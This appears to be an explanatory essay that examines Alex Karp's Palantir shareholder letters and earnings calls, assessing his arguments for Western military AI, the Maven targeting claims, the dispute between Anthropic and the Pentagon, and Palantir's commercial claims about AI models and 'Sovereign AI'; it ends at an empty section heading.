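# Alex Karp's Shareholder Letters and Earnings Calls on AI and the West

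## What are Karp's letters and earnings calls, and how did they begin?

Alex Karp is a co-founder and the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data software to armies, intelligence agencies and large businesses. Like the head of any company with publicly traded shares, he reports to investors every three months. He does this in letters to shareholders, which Palantir publishes with its results, and on earnings calls, where executives present the results publicly and take questions. He also uses the letters and calls to argue about war, Silicon Valley, the standing of the United States and its allies and, in recent years, artificial intelligence.

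Palantir began in 2003 with software for American counterterrorism. Its first product, Gotham, helps defence and intelligence analysts plan operations and find patterns across scattered records, such as intercepted signals and informants' reports. Foundry does a similar job for companies, bringing data from separate systems into one place. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), announced in April 2023, connects an organisation's data and operations to large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue rose 96% from a year earlier to $2.3 billion, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). Its profit was $1.128 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Palantir Technologies Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026).

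Karp's first letter to public investors dates from August 2020, when Palantir had never made an annual profit. It opens the company's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020). Companies file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before their shares trade publicly, to disclose their business, accounts and risks. Companies usually go public by selling new shares, with banks underwriting the sale. Palantir chose a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell their shares on the exchange and buy and sell orders set the opening price. The investors Karp was addressing would therefore be buying from existing shareholders, and the company raised no money from the listing.

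The calls started that November and follow the usual format for earnings calls. The November 2, 2026 call, a 46-minute recording from Palantir (2026), opens with a member of the finance team reading the legal caution about forward-looking statements. Shareholders can submit questions beforehand and vote on them, as Palantir (2022) explained in a notice of an earlier call.

### The letter in the 2020 prospectus

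The 2020 letter is two pages long and has five numbered parts. Karp starts from the premise that "our welfare and security depend on effective software". In calm times, he writes, software helps institutions serve the public, and in a crisis it can determine whether they survive. He says that government agencies have faltered and that some institutions will collapse. He argues that custom tools go out of date before anyone can install them, so an institution needs a general platform, of the kind Palantir sells, for modelling its world and making decisions. A second part praises the company's culture, in which people supposedly waste no time claiming credit or dodging blame.

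Karp begins the third part by conceding that software that helps a state watch its adversaries, or helps soldiers carry out attacks, sets collective security against privacy and raises questions about "the power of machines". He does not try to settle these questions, but asks who should have the authority to settle them, which he considers more fundamental. Society has left a small group of engineers in one corner of the country to build its software, and he asks whether it also wants to leave them its moral and philosophical questions. He writes that they may know more than most people about software, but not about "how society should be organized or what justice requires".

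He then contrasts Palantir with Silicon Valley's consumer internet companies, which he says sell their users' thoughts and habits to advertisers. Palantir, he says, has repeatedly refused to collect or sell data, yet it is defence work that has become controversial. (Fortune (2023) recalled that Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project.) Karp argues that because the corporation is a creation of the state, the public will tolerate technology companies only if they build something that serves the public. He adds that a country that sends soldiers into danger owes them the tools for the job. "We have chosen sides," he writes, and Palantir stands by its partners even when that is inconvenient. He ends by tying the survival of democratic government to the right technology.

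Karp is right that skill at writing code brings no special insight into justice. But the same is true of the skills of generals, ministers and Palantir's own executives, and ruling out one group does not show who should decide instead. Karp does not name anyone in the letter, but he had done so a year earlier, in a 2019 Washington Post opinion piece that TriplePundit described as critical of Google. Posner, writing for New York University's business school, quotes the piece as assigning such decisions to "elected representatives and judges". That premise makes the argument coherent, since voters choose governments, governments make the rules, and companies supply lawful tools.

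Posner's answer to the opinion piece also applies to the completed argument. He writes that companies still decide with whom they do business and have to address the harm that follows. Palantir makes such decisions openly. Elsewhere in the S-1, it excludes from its market estimate the countries where it has chosen not to sell, and it says that it does not work with adversaries of the United States. Those may be good choices, but they are moral judgements by a software company. In the letter, Karp also does not distinguish between an engineer refusing to work on a weapons project and an engineer ruling on the matter for everyone. The refusal is a much smaller decision because it concerns the engineer's own labour.

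### Votes, losses and the market for patriotism

The same filing describes Palantir's unusual voting structure. Class A shares, which are sold to the public, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class F shares carry a variable number, which lets the founders Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen control up to 49.999999% of all votes, provided that they and certain affiliates keep a minimum holding, initially 100 million shares. When trading began, Thiel owned just over 15% of the company, Karp 5% and Cohen 2%, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The three could therefore cast almost half the votes with about 22% of the shares. The Motley Fool (2020) noted that because the founders can adjust their total on their own, other shareholders may not know before a meeting how much their votes will count.

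Palantir defends the arrangement in the filing as a way to protect risk-taking and long-term goals. Large investors objected. Borrus (2020), in *Council of Institutional Investors urges Palantir board to ensure voting rights*, wrote that the structure was "not substantially dissimilar" from those at the companies Karp was distancing himself from, and asked for equal votes within seven years. Chapman (2020), in *Palantir CEO to investors*, reported that executives did not address the issue at their presentation to investors on September 9. They also did not answer questions about Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Karp advised anyone who wanted other clients or another culture to "pick a different company".

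Within the law, the founders have the decisive say over which army or police force Palantir will serve, and shareholders who disagree would need nearly every remaining vote to overrule them. This doesn't refute the letter, because voting rights in a company and authority over state surveillance are separate matters.

In 2019 Palantir lost $579.6 million on revenue of $742.6 million. Excluding the cost of paying staff in shares, it lost $337.7 million. Revenue grew 49% in the first half of 2020 and the loss shrank, but the company still warned that it might never become profitable.

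The patriotic theme also has a commercial side, because a loss-making company needs a large market ahead of it. Shen (2020), in *Palantir’s filing to go public invokes patriotism and attacks Silicon Valley*, notes that businesses supplied 53% of revenue in 2019, but Palantir estimated its potential government market at $63 billion and its commercial one at $56 billion. The government figure is rough. Palantir's staff assumed that about 5% of relevant public spending goes on software and consulting, then applied a further percentage for the share they believed the company could win. Palantir had also recently succeeded in a 2016 lawsuit over how the US Army bought software, and it stated the aim of becoming the default operating system for data across the US government. The patriotism could be sincere and still help sales, so a buyer of the shares in 2020 had reason to read "we have chosen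 sides" partly as a statement about future customers.

### The objections of 2020

Irina Raicu, the director of internet ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told MarketWatch that the letter contained "very old (and repeatedly debunked) Silicon Valley tropes". The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Palantir Takes Swings at Silicon Valley on its way to Wall Street* reports that she disputed three points but describes only two. One was Karp's remark that Americans will "remain tolerant" of the Valley's excesses only on certain conditions. Raicu replied that they had not been tolerant for years. In the letter, Karp assumes this tolerance and calls the public's bargain with the industry mostly "consensual", but he offers no evidence for either.

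Raicu also argues that Palantir's clients in law enforcement and intelligence "do not represent a different 'side' from the American public". In the letter, the phrase about sides comes at the end of an attack on Silicon Valley, so it is easy to read it as she did. Later in the prospectus, Palantir makes clear that the sides are the United States and its allies against their adversaries. Read that way, the phrase is no longer open to most of her objection, but the question remains of what the company owes to Americans who are themselves under surveillance.

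The Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* reports that Los Angeles police used Gotham to track people through the city and draw up lists of "chronic offenders", under a programme that ended after complaints of unfairness to Black and Latino communities. Palantir defends itself by saying that it neither owns nor sells data and that its software lets customers control who sees what. That distinguishes it from an advertising company but does little for someone who objects to the police search itself, and Karp concedes in the third part that the privacy question is real. The newspaper also cites a risk factor in which Palantir warned that seeming to yield to activists could damage its relations with government customers, which made standing by partners a business requirement too.

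Karp writes only that engineers know no better than others what justice requires, so some of the mockery was misplaced. Euromoney's *Corporate finance* column mocked Palantir for claiming to know "what justice requires", and the marketing professor Scott Galloway made much the same joke on his blog, Prof Galloway. Quartz was more accurate in complaining that Palantir was offering "product-market fit" where readers might expect a theory of justice, because the government wants good technology, many good technologists are having doubts, and Palantir will supply it. Quartz also pointed out that Thiel had spent his career on schemes to reorganise society, from floating settlements to ending college. A writer quoted in ArnoldIT's *Palantir Has Only Unicorn Scorn for Fellow Travelers* (2020) observed that Thiel also sat on the board of Facebook, which fits Karp's description of firms that sell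 their users' inner lives. These facts don't make Karp's claim about engineers false, but they make it harder to treat Palantir as an outsider to the class he criticises.

### The annual letter of February 2022

Karp returned to the subject on February 14, 2022, three days before Palantir reported its 2021 results. Palantir's *Annual Letter from the Chief Executive Officer* (2022) repeats the case against the consumer internet in harsher words. It says the software industry has become "extractive" and calls its products "essentially parasitic". In 2020 Karp had denied that an "engineering elite" possessed special moral knowledge. In the 2022 letter he writes that a "technocratic elite" in Silicon Valley may believe most of the world's moral and political questions are settled, and may dismiss the public's disagreement as inconvenient. He doesn't name or quote anyone to support this accusation.

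Karp's criticism has also widened to an American "ruling class" whose interests, he writes, are drifting away from the public's, and a governing elite that "does not bear the costs of our nation's defense". This partly fills the gap of 2020, because the wronged party is now the broader public, but he still does not describe how that public should exercise its authority over software or over Palantir. He is franker than before about the company's own role, writing that all technology is dangerous, including Palantir's, and that the company's products have both saved and taken lives. He describes a "fortunate union" between Palantir's business and its moral objectives but does not say what the company would do if the two conflicted.

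Neither letter uses the phrase "the West" or mentions artificial intelligence, although the product pages of the 2020 prospectus list AI among the platforms' components. By January 2023, Karp was describing Palantir's mission as defending the West and its values, as Fortune reported from the World Economic Forum. That April, he argued for military AI in a letter about AIP.

### The quarterly letters

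The regular series of letters began on May 9, 2022. Palantir's *Events* page shows a letter with every set of quarterly results from then until May 2026. Two more followed that August and November, for a total of nineteen.

Karp's first letter went out on a morning when Palantir had reported a quarterly loss of $101 million, more than analysts expected, and its shares fell by more than 20% to a record low. He opened with the war in Ukraine, writing that the world "significantly underestimates" the threat of nuclear conflict in Eastern Europe (quoted in Marquardt, 2022, *Peter Thiel’s surveillance firm warns the world ‘significantly underestimates’ the risk*). He argued that any intervention should therefore be targeted, and that leaders should try to "inhabit" the mind of an adversary they hope to defeat. He cited the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, lamented that few Americans say what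 they think, and dismissed the metaverse, the virtual world then in fashion among technology companies, as a distraction from real conflicts. He also wrote "This is our moment" and forecast that revenue from American businesses would double to $400 million that year.

Palantir's sales forecast also took account of the war. In its results release that day, Palantir (2022) forecast $470 million in revenue for the next quarter and attributed part of the possible upside to its role in "responding to developing geopolitical events". Karp was urging restraint, and his warning about escalation may well have been right. But readers could see that instability abroad was good for the company, as he had acknowledged in the past.

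*How Palantir's CEO forged a connection with investors*, by Mathews, gives the fullest account of how the letters are written. The letters appear in English, French and German and run from a few hundred words to about 1,500. Karp writes them with Nicholas Zamiska, who works in the chief executive's office and co-wrote the 2025 book *The Technological Republic* with him. Lisa Gordon, the head of communications, told Mathews that she reads each letter before publication but "never" edits it, and that only Karp and Zamiska discuss the text. This is the company's own description, but the letters do not read as though a press office had edited them. Karp is less restrained when he speaks. In August 2026 The Stack found his language on the call and in interviews "more lurid" than in that quarter's letter.

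Karp did not want to hold earnings calls. "I kind of thought the whole thing was BS," he told Mathews. He presents the letters as a way to explain Palantir directly to people who want to understand it, probably because their own money is at stake. Many of them are enthusiastic retail investors. He wants to show the thinking behind contentious work, such as the contracts with ICE and with Israel, and to show that the company's beliefs shape its products. He says one of those beliefs, that the West is superior and America leads it, is "basically in every letter", but the 2020 letter makes no such claim.

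He also told Mathews that people find out whether they agree when someone sets out his assumptions and debates them. The early letters set out his assumptions unevenly, and the 2020 letter omits the one its argument most depends on. Debate was also missing in September 2020, when the investors who asked about voting power and ICE got no reply.

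## How do they argue that the West must build military AI?

Karp made his first extended case for military AI on April 7, 2023, in a letter titled "Our New Platform", which announced AIP. He imagined an intelligence analyst in an allied European country asking the software which special forces units were closest to the enemy's tanks and had enough Javelin anti-tank missiles to attack, and which tanks were most vulnerable. In an extract included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare* (2023), he conceded that the risks to individual rights, and perhaps to physical safety, are "significant and apparent to most". He also wondered whether consciousness might emerge from any sufficiently complex system.

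Karp rejected a widely signed open letter that had just asked for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. He wrote that AI had been and would remain "determinative on the battlefield", and that others could debate the merits of going ahead, but "we will not stand still while our adversaries move ahead". Clark (2023), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes these lines in the newsletter *Import AI 330* and comments that states rarely slow down when their survival is at stake, as it is in war.

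In his letter of May 8, 2023, the first quarterly letter after the announcement, Karp writes that undemocratic regimes will not let "such moral considerations" restrain their development of AI, a line that later reports often repeat. The Stack has since attributed it to an earnings call, but its own report from the week of the letter, *Palantir's CEO*, quotes it from the letter. In the preceding sentence, Karp gives industry a large part in setting the limits on AI, writing that how far democracies curtail it will depend on whether the software industry can build guardrails that both constrain the technology and make it useful.

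On the call that day, he said more bluntly that AIP could help create software "so obviously dominant that adversaries quiver and scurry away" instead of attacking. According to the transcript in StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc (PLTR) 2023 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, he switched freely between talking about armies and companies, promising to disrupt "our adversaries" and "our competitors" in quick succession.

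### The essay and the Senate statement

The fullest version of the argument appeared outside the letters, in a New York Times essay of July 25, 2023. Karp (2023) opens with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later said that its physicists "have known sin", and closes with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to look into such a weapon. Karp argues that rivals will develop military AI whatever the West does and will not stop for "theatrical debates" about the technology. He also argues that "hard power in this century will be built on software", and that a credible threat of force is often what keeps the peace. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers an April 2026 statement in which Palantir reused the phrase "theatrical debates".

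Karp does accept limits. He wants technical barriers and regulation to limit AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, submitted to a group of US senators in December 2023, Karp (2023) says that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them "to the greatest extent possible", and calls for human oversight in defence. He adds that a clearer picture of the battlefield could limit harm to civilians and help investigators examine possible breaches of the law of war. These commitments are sensible but loose, and he does not name in either text any military use of AI that he would forbid.

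The Senate statement is much more specific about purchasing. Karp notes that the Pentagon had requested $842 billion for the 2024 fiscal year and set aside only $1.8 billion of it, about 0.2%, for AI. He asks for 1%, or $8.42 billion. He also wants Congress to require the Pentagon to buy commercial AI wherever a commercial product exists, and to buy software from firms whose core expertise is software. He suggests that established companies use the authorisations they already hold to handle security accreditation for start-ups that struggle with it. Palantir was already selling this service as FedStart.

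That summer, David Meyer (2023) warned readers in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* to "beware the power of self-interest" in people calling for closer ties between the military and the technology sector. He made the same point about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, whose venture firm had invested in a military AI company. Karp had acknowledged in the essay that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", because defence agencies use its software for work such as target selection, but he argued that its interests and America's are "fundamentally aligned". As evidence, he said the company never had to pull out of Russia because it was never there.

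That reply has some weight, because staying out of Russia meant giving up possible sales. A seller can also be right about what a buyer needs. But even if the United States needs military AI, that doesn't mean it needs $8.42 billion of it in one year, or that the law should direct the money towards companies like Palantir. The company's interests can easily differ from the taxpayer's on those points.

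### Would rivals hold back?

Meyer allowed that China's progress in military AI might justify a closer partnership between the state and industry, but observed that "the knockout evidence isn't public". Karp's two texts don't supply it. The Senate statement says that China and Russia are rapidly bringing AI into their armed forces, but gives no figures for what either spends or has built. Few would dispute that great powers seek military advantage, but Karp needs to show the size of the gap, because how much any restraint would harm the West depends on it.

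Karp has sometimes argued against himself on that subject. In an interview published in April 2023, *The leading light in Kyiv’s fight against war crimes* (Wright, 2023), he said he would be "the first person arguing for a pause" in a world where the West had no adversaries. He also said that language models are "much harder to build and to wield in authoritarian contexts", which gave the West a structural advantage. If so, a six-month pause would be less dangerous than he suggested. He answered that the West should press its advantage and could not risk disarming.

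Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, described China differently less than two years later. The Stack reported that on the February 2025 call he called the engineering of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "exquisite" and said it was facile to claim that the Chinese only copy. His remarks strengthen the case that there is a race, but they also make the structural advantage look much less real.

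Even if no side will stop building military AI alone, they might agree to stop together. Karp told Wright that China, Russia and America could not coordinate effectively "because we don't share the same economic or political interests". The Cold War is a strong counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union shared very little, but they still signed treaties limiting nuclear tests and missiles because neither wanted a war that would destroy both. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose views on the uses of threatened violence Karp quotes in the essay, co-wrote a book in 1961 on this kind of cooperation between enemies. Presidents Biden and Xi also reached a small agreement on AI in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

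A better argument for Karp's conclusion, which he does not use in the essay or the Senate statement, is that a general ban on military AI would be very hard to verify. Inspectors cannot count copies of a program the way satellites could count missile silos, and a bank and an artillery unit may use the same model. The difficulty of verification is less of an obstacle to narrow rules about particular weapons or decisions, but Karp's blanket "impossible" covers those as well.

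### Proof on the battlefield

On the call of February 5, 2024, an analyst from Bank of America asked about selling software to the Pentagon. Karp answered that "the reality of a disjointed violent world forces pareto-optimal conditions on institutions". Economists call an arrangement Pareto-optimal if no one can gain without someone else losing, but Karp seems to have meant simply that danger forces institutions to pick what works. He said the world was about to get more dangerous and every company would have to "prove their software works on the battlefield", according to Insider Monkey's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (NYSE:PLTR) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

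He pointed to Ukraine and Israel as places where buyers had chosen Palantir. According to another transcript, Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he would have preferred that the United States and its allies release software only after it had proved itself in combat. Palantir's revenue from the US government had grown only 6% from a year earlier, while its revenue from American companies had grown 70%, and Sankar warned that the work in conflict zones would take time to pay off.

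UnHerd remarked that "the prospect of WWIII is looking good for some people". The joke is fair about the incentive, but the short piece merges two of Karp's sentences and changes what he said would follow from American strength.

The best evidence for the claim that AI decides wars comes from Ukraine. Karp crossed into the country on foot in June 2022 to meet its government, according to Bergengruen (2024), a report on how technology companies used the war to test military AI. Wright reported that by the following spring Ukrainian forces had been using Palantir's software for months to target Russian tanks and artillery, and that defence experts credited it with helping them hold off a much larger army. Karp said the war would have gone very differently had Russia invested more in "algorithmic technology". He may be right, but Ukraine also had Western weapons and intelligence and soldiers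 defending their own country, and no one can rerun a battle without the software to see how much it mattered. In an interview covered by Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Sankar called the 2026 war in Iran the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI. His claim has the same weakness, and he made it while the fighting was still going on.

Palantir put numbers on one claim, saying on its third-quarter 2024 earnings call that its work on the Maven Smart System let an army unit match a targeting cell of 2,000 people with "roughly only 20". The Stack reported this under the headline *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*. Maven gathers data from satellites and other sensors, uses image recognition to pick out possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command.

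The comparison had appeared that August in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study (Probasco, 2024). Emelia Probasco writes that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. She studied how the military and its suppliers had built the system, and she chose not to publish details of its use. Her sentence comparing the 20 people with the Iraq cell has no footnote. She doesn't say whether "performance" means speed, the number of targets or the share that were correct, and she gives no error rate.

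The Iraq cell worked in a real war against people who were trying to hide, while the corps developed Maven in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Satellites and communications also improved in the twenty years between the two. Probasco doesn't say whether the 20 include the company engineers she saw working beside the soldiers. Part of the gain must come from replacing a manual process with a digital one, which any good software might do. Soldiers also sometimes switched the algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

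Palantir's share of the credit is also uncertain. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Palantir joined as one of many suppliers and later became a joint lead contractor, responsible mainly for the interface and workflow. The claim supports the conclusion that a system Palantir helped to build saved a lot of labour in an exercise, but it doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues more broadly that many claims for the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested" and that the risks to soldiers and civilians have not been addressed.

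The number also matters for human oversight. Army leaders hoped that Maven would let firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Divided equally among 20 people, that would leave each of them 72 seconds per decision. Rozouvan reported in *Special Report*, for the defence publisher Janes, that by May 2026 parts of the system could run automatically up to the point where a person approved the target, and that in trials a soldier had given that approval on a phone or tablet. A person still makes the decision, as Karp said one should, but he doesn't address in his statements how much judgement that person can exercise in the time available.

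### Does strength prevent war?

The essay's case for deterrence rests on Schelling, who wrote that "to be coercive, violence has to be anticipated". An enemy must know roughly what it faces. Everyone understood the power of the atomic bomb after August 1945, but Karp calls the capabilities of AI "far less visible". A rival that can't judge them may underrate them and attack anyway, or overrate them and panic. Battlefield use and loud public claims can both make hidden strength visible, so saying on an earnings call that adversaries will scurry away has some strategic logic, though the speaker also gains from exaggerating.

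Schelling also worried about the opposite danger. When striking first brings a large advantage, each side has reason to attack for fear that the other is about to, and neither has much time to check a false alarm. Software that shortens the path from sensor to weapon could add to that pressure. Karp accepts that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks", but replies that hesitation "will be punished". This explains why a country might accept the risk of escalation, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

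Part of his February 2024 answer suggests the opposite. He said the American economy was outgrowing China's, so adversaries could see that "America is going to be stronger tomorrow than today". He thought it rational for them to respond by making the world more dangerous now. This is a familiar explanation of why wars start, and it means that a growing lead can provoke an attack before it deters one. The two ideas are compatible if the West is already strong enough to get through the dangerous period safely. Karp would then need to show that faster investment in AI deters China sooner than it alarms it.

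Sankar made the argument more forcefully a year later. In his prepared remarks for the February 2025 call he spoke of competing with China, but elsewhere on the call, The Stack reported, he said "we are at war with China". He described an economic war fought through intellectual property theft, an opium war fought with fentanyl, and a diplomatic war fought through loans to poorer countries. Some of these are serious grievances, but none is combat, and military AI would do little about trade rules or drugs. If they all count as war, then strength has already failed to prevent it. Even as a figure of speech, "war" is a risky word to use about a nuclear power when the aim is to avoid an actual war.

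### Huntington on "organized violence"

Karp's letter of the same day ended with a quotation from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote that the West rose "by its superiority in applying organized violence" rather than through the superiority of its ideas, values or religion. The quoted passage ends, "Westerners often forget this fact; non-Westerners never do."

The lines come from *The Clash of Civilizations* (1996), where Huntington explains how Europeans came to rule so much of the world after 1500. He credits ocean navigation, better weapons and better-trained troops. The ellipsis in the quotation replaces his aside that few people from other civilisations converted to Western beliefs. The passage explains what made the conquests possible without saying they were right, and the last sentence is partly a reminder of how they look to the conquered.

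Huntington's account is compatible with the belief in Western superiority that Karp told Fortune (2025) was in nearly every letter. Western values can be better even if they don't explain Western success, and someone who thinks they are better has good reason to want them well defended. The essay had made much the same point in 2023, when it said that free societies need "something more than moral appeal" to prevail. But Karp can't treat Western success as evidence for Western values, because Huntington attributes that success to something else. Karp had come close to doing so in the Wright interview, where he said that the rule of law and constitutional government would help Britain and America pull ahead in AI. If free institutions produce better weapons, then values do help explain power, and Huntington's contrast between the two is too sharp for Karp's purposes.

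Huntington's advice partly supports Karp. Late in the book, he recommends that the West keep its technological and military superiority. But he also calls the belief that Western culture is universal false, immoral and dangerous, and warns that intervening in other civilisations may be the greatest source of instability in the world. Karp cites Huntington at the end of his letter but gives no hint of these warnings.

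### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic did not want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department used Claude mainly through Palantir's software. "We are legitimately still in the middle of all this," Karp told Fortune (2026) at a Palantir conference that March, adding, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

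Karp argued in his 2020 letter that engineers have no special claim to settle moral questions. By that reasoning, Anthropic was overstepping. But in his May 2023 letter he looked to the software industry for guardrails, and a supplier that refuses to support certain uses provides a crude one.

The remark about the stack also matters because whoever runs the models for the military has to build the permissions, the records and the points at which a person must approve an action. On the May 2023 call, Karp listed "Who makes the lethal decision?" among the problems Palantir had worked on in designing its products. Officials can set the rule in law or in a contract, but where they leave it vague, Palantir's engineers will have to fill in the rest.

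## Who do they say will gain from AI, and do the company's results show it?

Karp's economic argument also centres on running AI models for others, as Palantir does for the Pentagon. He expects the gains from AI to go mainly to institutions that rebuild themselves around software like Palantir's, and to the company that supplies it.

Karp first pointed to demand for AIP, which he called "without precedent" in the May 2023 letter, a month after Palantir announced it. In the February 2024 letter he wrote that American businesses' demand for language models "continues to be unrelenting". He had been too optimistic about these customers before, forecasting $400 million in revenue from them for 2022 when they brought in $335 million. But later results support his claims. American businesses paid Palantir $397 million in the third quarter of 2025 alone and $984 million a year later, when they spent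 more than the US government for the first time, as Gerut reported.

When Palantir published its results in August 2025, Karp told CNBC that he wanted to increase revenue tenfold while cutting staff from about 4,100 to 3,600. In the May 2026 letter, quoted in Constellation Research's *Palantir's US commercial, government deals surge in Q1* (2026), he praised the company's "hiring discipline" and put annualised revenue per employee at $1.5 million. First-quarter revenue was $1.63 billion, or about $6.5 billion a year, which implies roughly 4,350 employees. The workforce had therefore grown since August, although revenue per employee was also much higher.

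A software company can also sell the same product again at little extra cost, which a hospital or shipyard can't do, so Palantir's ratio is a poor guide to other employers. Its executives tell customers' workers to expect more jobs. Sankar's evidence on the February 2026 call was a submarine supplier or yard that added a third shift because faster planning had left more work ready to start. This is a good example of how automation can create work, but it is only one case.

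### If language models become interchangeable

By February 2026 Karp was arguing that language models have little value on their own. He wrote in that month's letter that they "alone will not lead us to salvation", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Palantir delivers strong Q4, sees 2026 US commercial revenue surge ahead*. The Daily Upside quoted a similar line, that the models "are little without" software to organise them.

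Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue officer, gave the economic reasoning on the call. He said better models were driving "the commoditization of cognition", according to Statementdog's transcript, *Palantir Technologies Inc (PLTR) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A commodity is something, such as wheat, that differs little from one seller to the next, so competition pushes its price down towards the cost of producing it. Buyers then use more of it and pay for whatever makes it useful. On the May 2026 call, according to notes by hochstat, Sankar said that the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, had cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and had since become about 1,000 times cheaper, which would be about two cents.

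On top of AI models, Palantir mainly sells the Ontology, a structured description of a customer's business that links a model to the right data and limits what it may do. A model may write a perfect purchase order, but a factory can't use it if the model has no access to the stock records and no authority to buy. On the May 2026 call, Karp complained about rival tools that "the appearance of software working is not software working", as reported in the Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO warns 'AI slop' competitors*.

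In the letter that accompanied that call, he went much further and claimed that nearly all AI work that creates value runs on Palantir. But on the November 2026 call, he listed Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Palantir among the very few companies that value was moving to (transcript of the recording, Palantir, 2026). Sankar conceded on the same call that in coding, selling a model directly to the worker was a "perfect product market fit".

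The commodity argument may apply to Palantir too. Much of the company's work consists of connecting data systems and building software around a customer's procedures, and AI is making that work cheap. Sankar gave the best example in February 2026, when he said that AI FDE, a Palantir tool that automates its own engineers' work, could move a company between two versions of SAP's business software in as little as two weeks instead of years. If a model can do that inside Palantir's platform, a competitor or the customer's own staff may soon be able to do it outside the platform. Prices would then fall for the software as well as the models, and most of the gain would go to the customers. The argument may also be wrong about the best models. Even if last year's became commodities, new ones may not, because buyers will pay extra for a model that does something the others can't.

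Fore (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* that worries of this kind had weighed on the shares for a year. Palantir's best reply is that its customers keep spending. Its net dollar retention reached 165% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning existing customers were spending about $1.65 for every dollar they had spent a year before. This makes it hard to argue that models have already replaced Palantir, but it is weaker evidence that they won't in the next five years.

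Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, raised this problem with Karp on the November call, saying that Anthropic's S-1 showed that about half of its customers worked with it directly. Karp answered that Palantir could not meet the demand it already had, so it didn't need those who weren't convinced, and that Anthropic was enlarging the market for both companies. He added, "I don't know at what point we become competitive with each other." This candid answer is hard to reconcile with the May letter.

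Palantir and Anthropic both cite the insurer AIG as a success. Sankar noted that Anthropic's filing describes how AIG automated part of its underwriting, and said that the whole process runs in Palantir's AIP. If so, AIG needed both a model and the software around it, and neither supplier has shown how much of the benefit came from its product.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might have tested whether AI models are interchangeable. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that Anthropic had served the government through Palantir for more than a year. If models are interchangeable, losing one supplier should do Palantir little harm, and its US government revenue grew 96% in the third quarter. But Karp said in November that Palantir was working "very effectively" with both Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the growth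 doesn't show how Palantir would manage without Anthropic.

### Sovereign AI

Since the summer of 2026, Palantir's answer to the model makers has been "Sovereign AI". A customer takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trains it further on its own records and keeps control of the result. Palantir's executives say this protects the customer's "alpha", an investor's term for an edge over the competition. They say closed models put that edge at risk because their makers take customers' private data. Fore notes that those companies dispute this.

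Palantir's executives gave some impressive examples on the November call. Taylor said the defence contractor L3Harris had trained an open model on its own data in under 48 hours, beaten the frontier model it had been using and cut costs by 95%, in preliminary results. Sankar said a model of 30 billion parameters, small enough for a military unit with limited power and no connection, had outperformed OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.6 Sol on a specific task in a Pacific exercise. A small model trained for one job can quite plausibly beat a general one at that job. But Palantir chose the examples, and its executives described no customer for whom the method had failed.

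Karp gave looser figures on the call, saying that new customers used to start at about $250,000 and now start at "like $25 million". The four pilot projects that Taylor had described a few minutes earlier cost between $1 million and $3 million. Three led to contracts worth between $11.5 million and $29 million a year, and the fourth led first to a $3 million contract and then to one worth $15 million. Palantir has signed larger first deals, including one for $96 million with a healthcare company in 2025, but $25 million was not the usual entry price.

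A company that owns its trained model is also only partly "sovereign". It no longer depends on the model's maker, but it depends on Palantir if the model works only with data and procedures arranged in Palantir's Ontology. Karp presents this as a selling point, saying "once you go Palantir, you don't go back". The problem is bigger for a European government, because many Europeans use "digital sovereignty" to mean relying less on American suppliers.

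Karp remains confident despite all this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) quotes a written statement, published with the November results, in which he called Sovereign AI the cause of "the most dramatic dichotomy between haves and have nots" he had seen in 30 years of business. In the letter he wrote that every industry "will either be remade or set briskly aside". According to Taylor and Glazer on the call, the Sovereign AI revolution had begun one quarter earlier.

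### Which countries are the have-nots?

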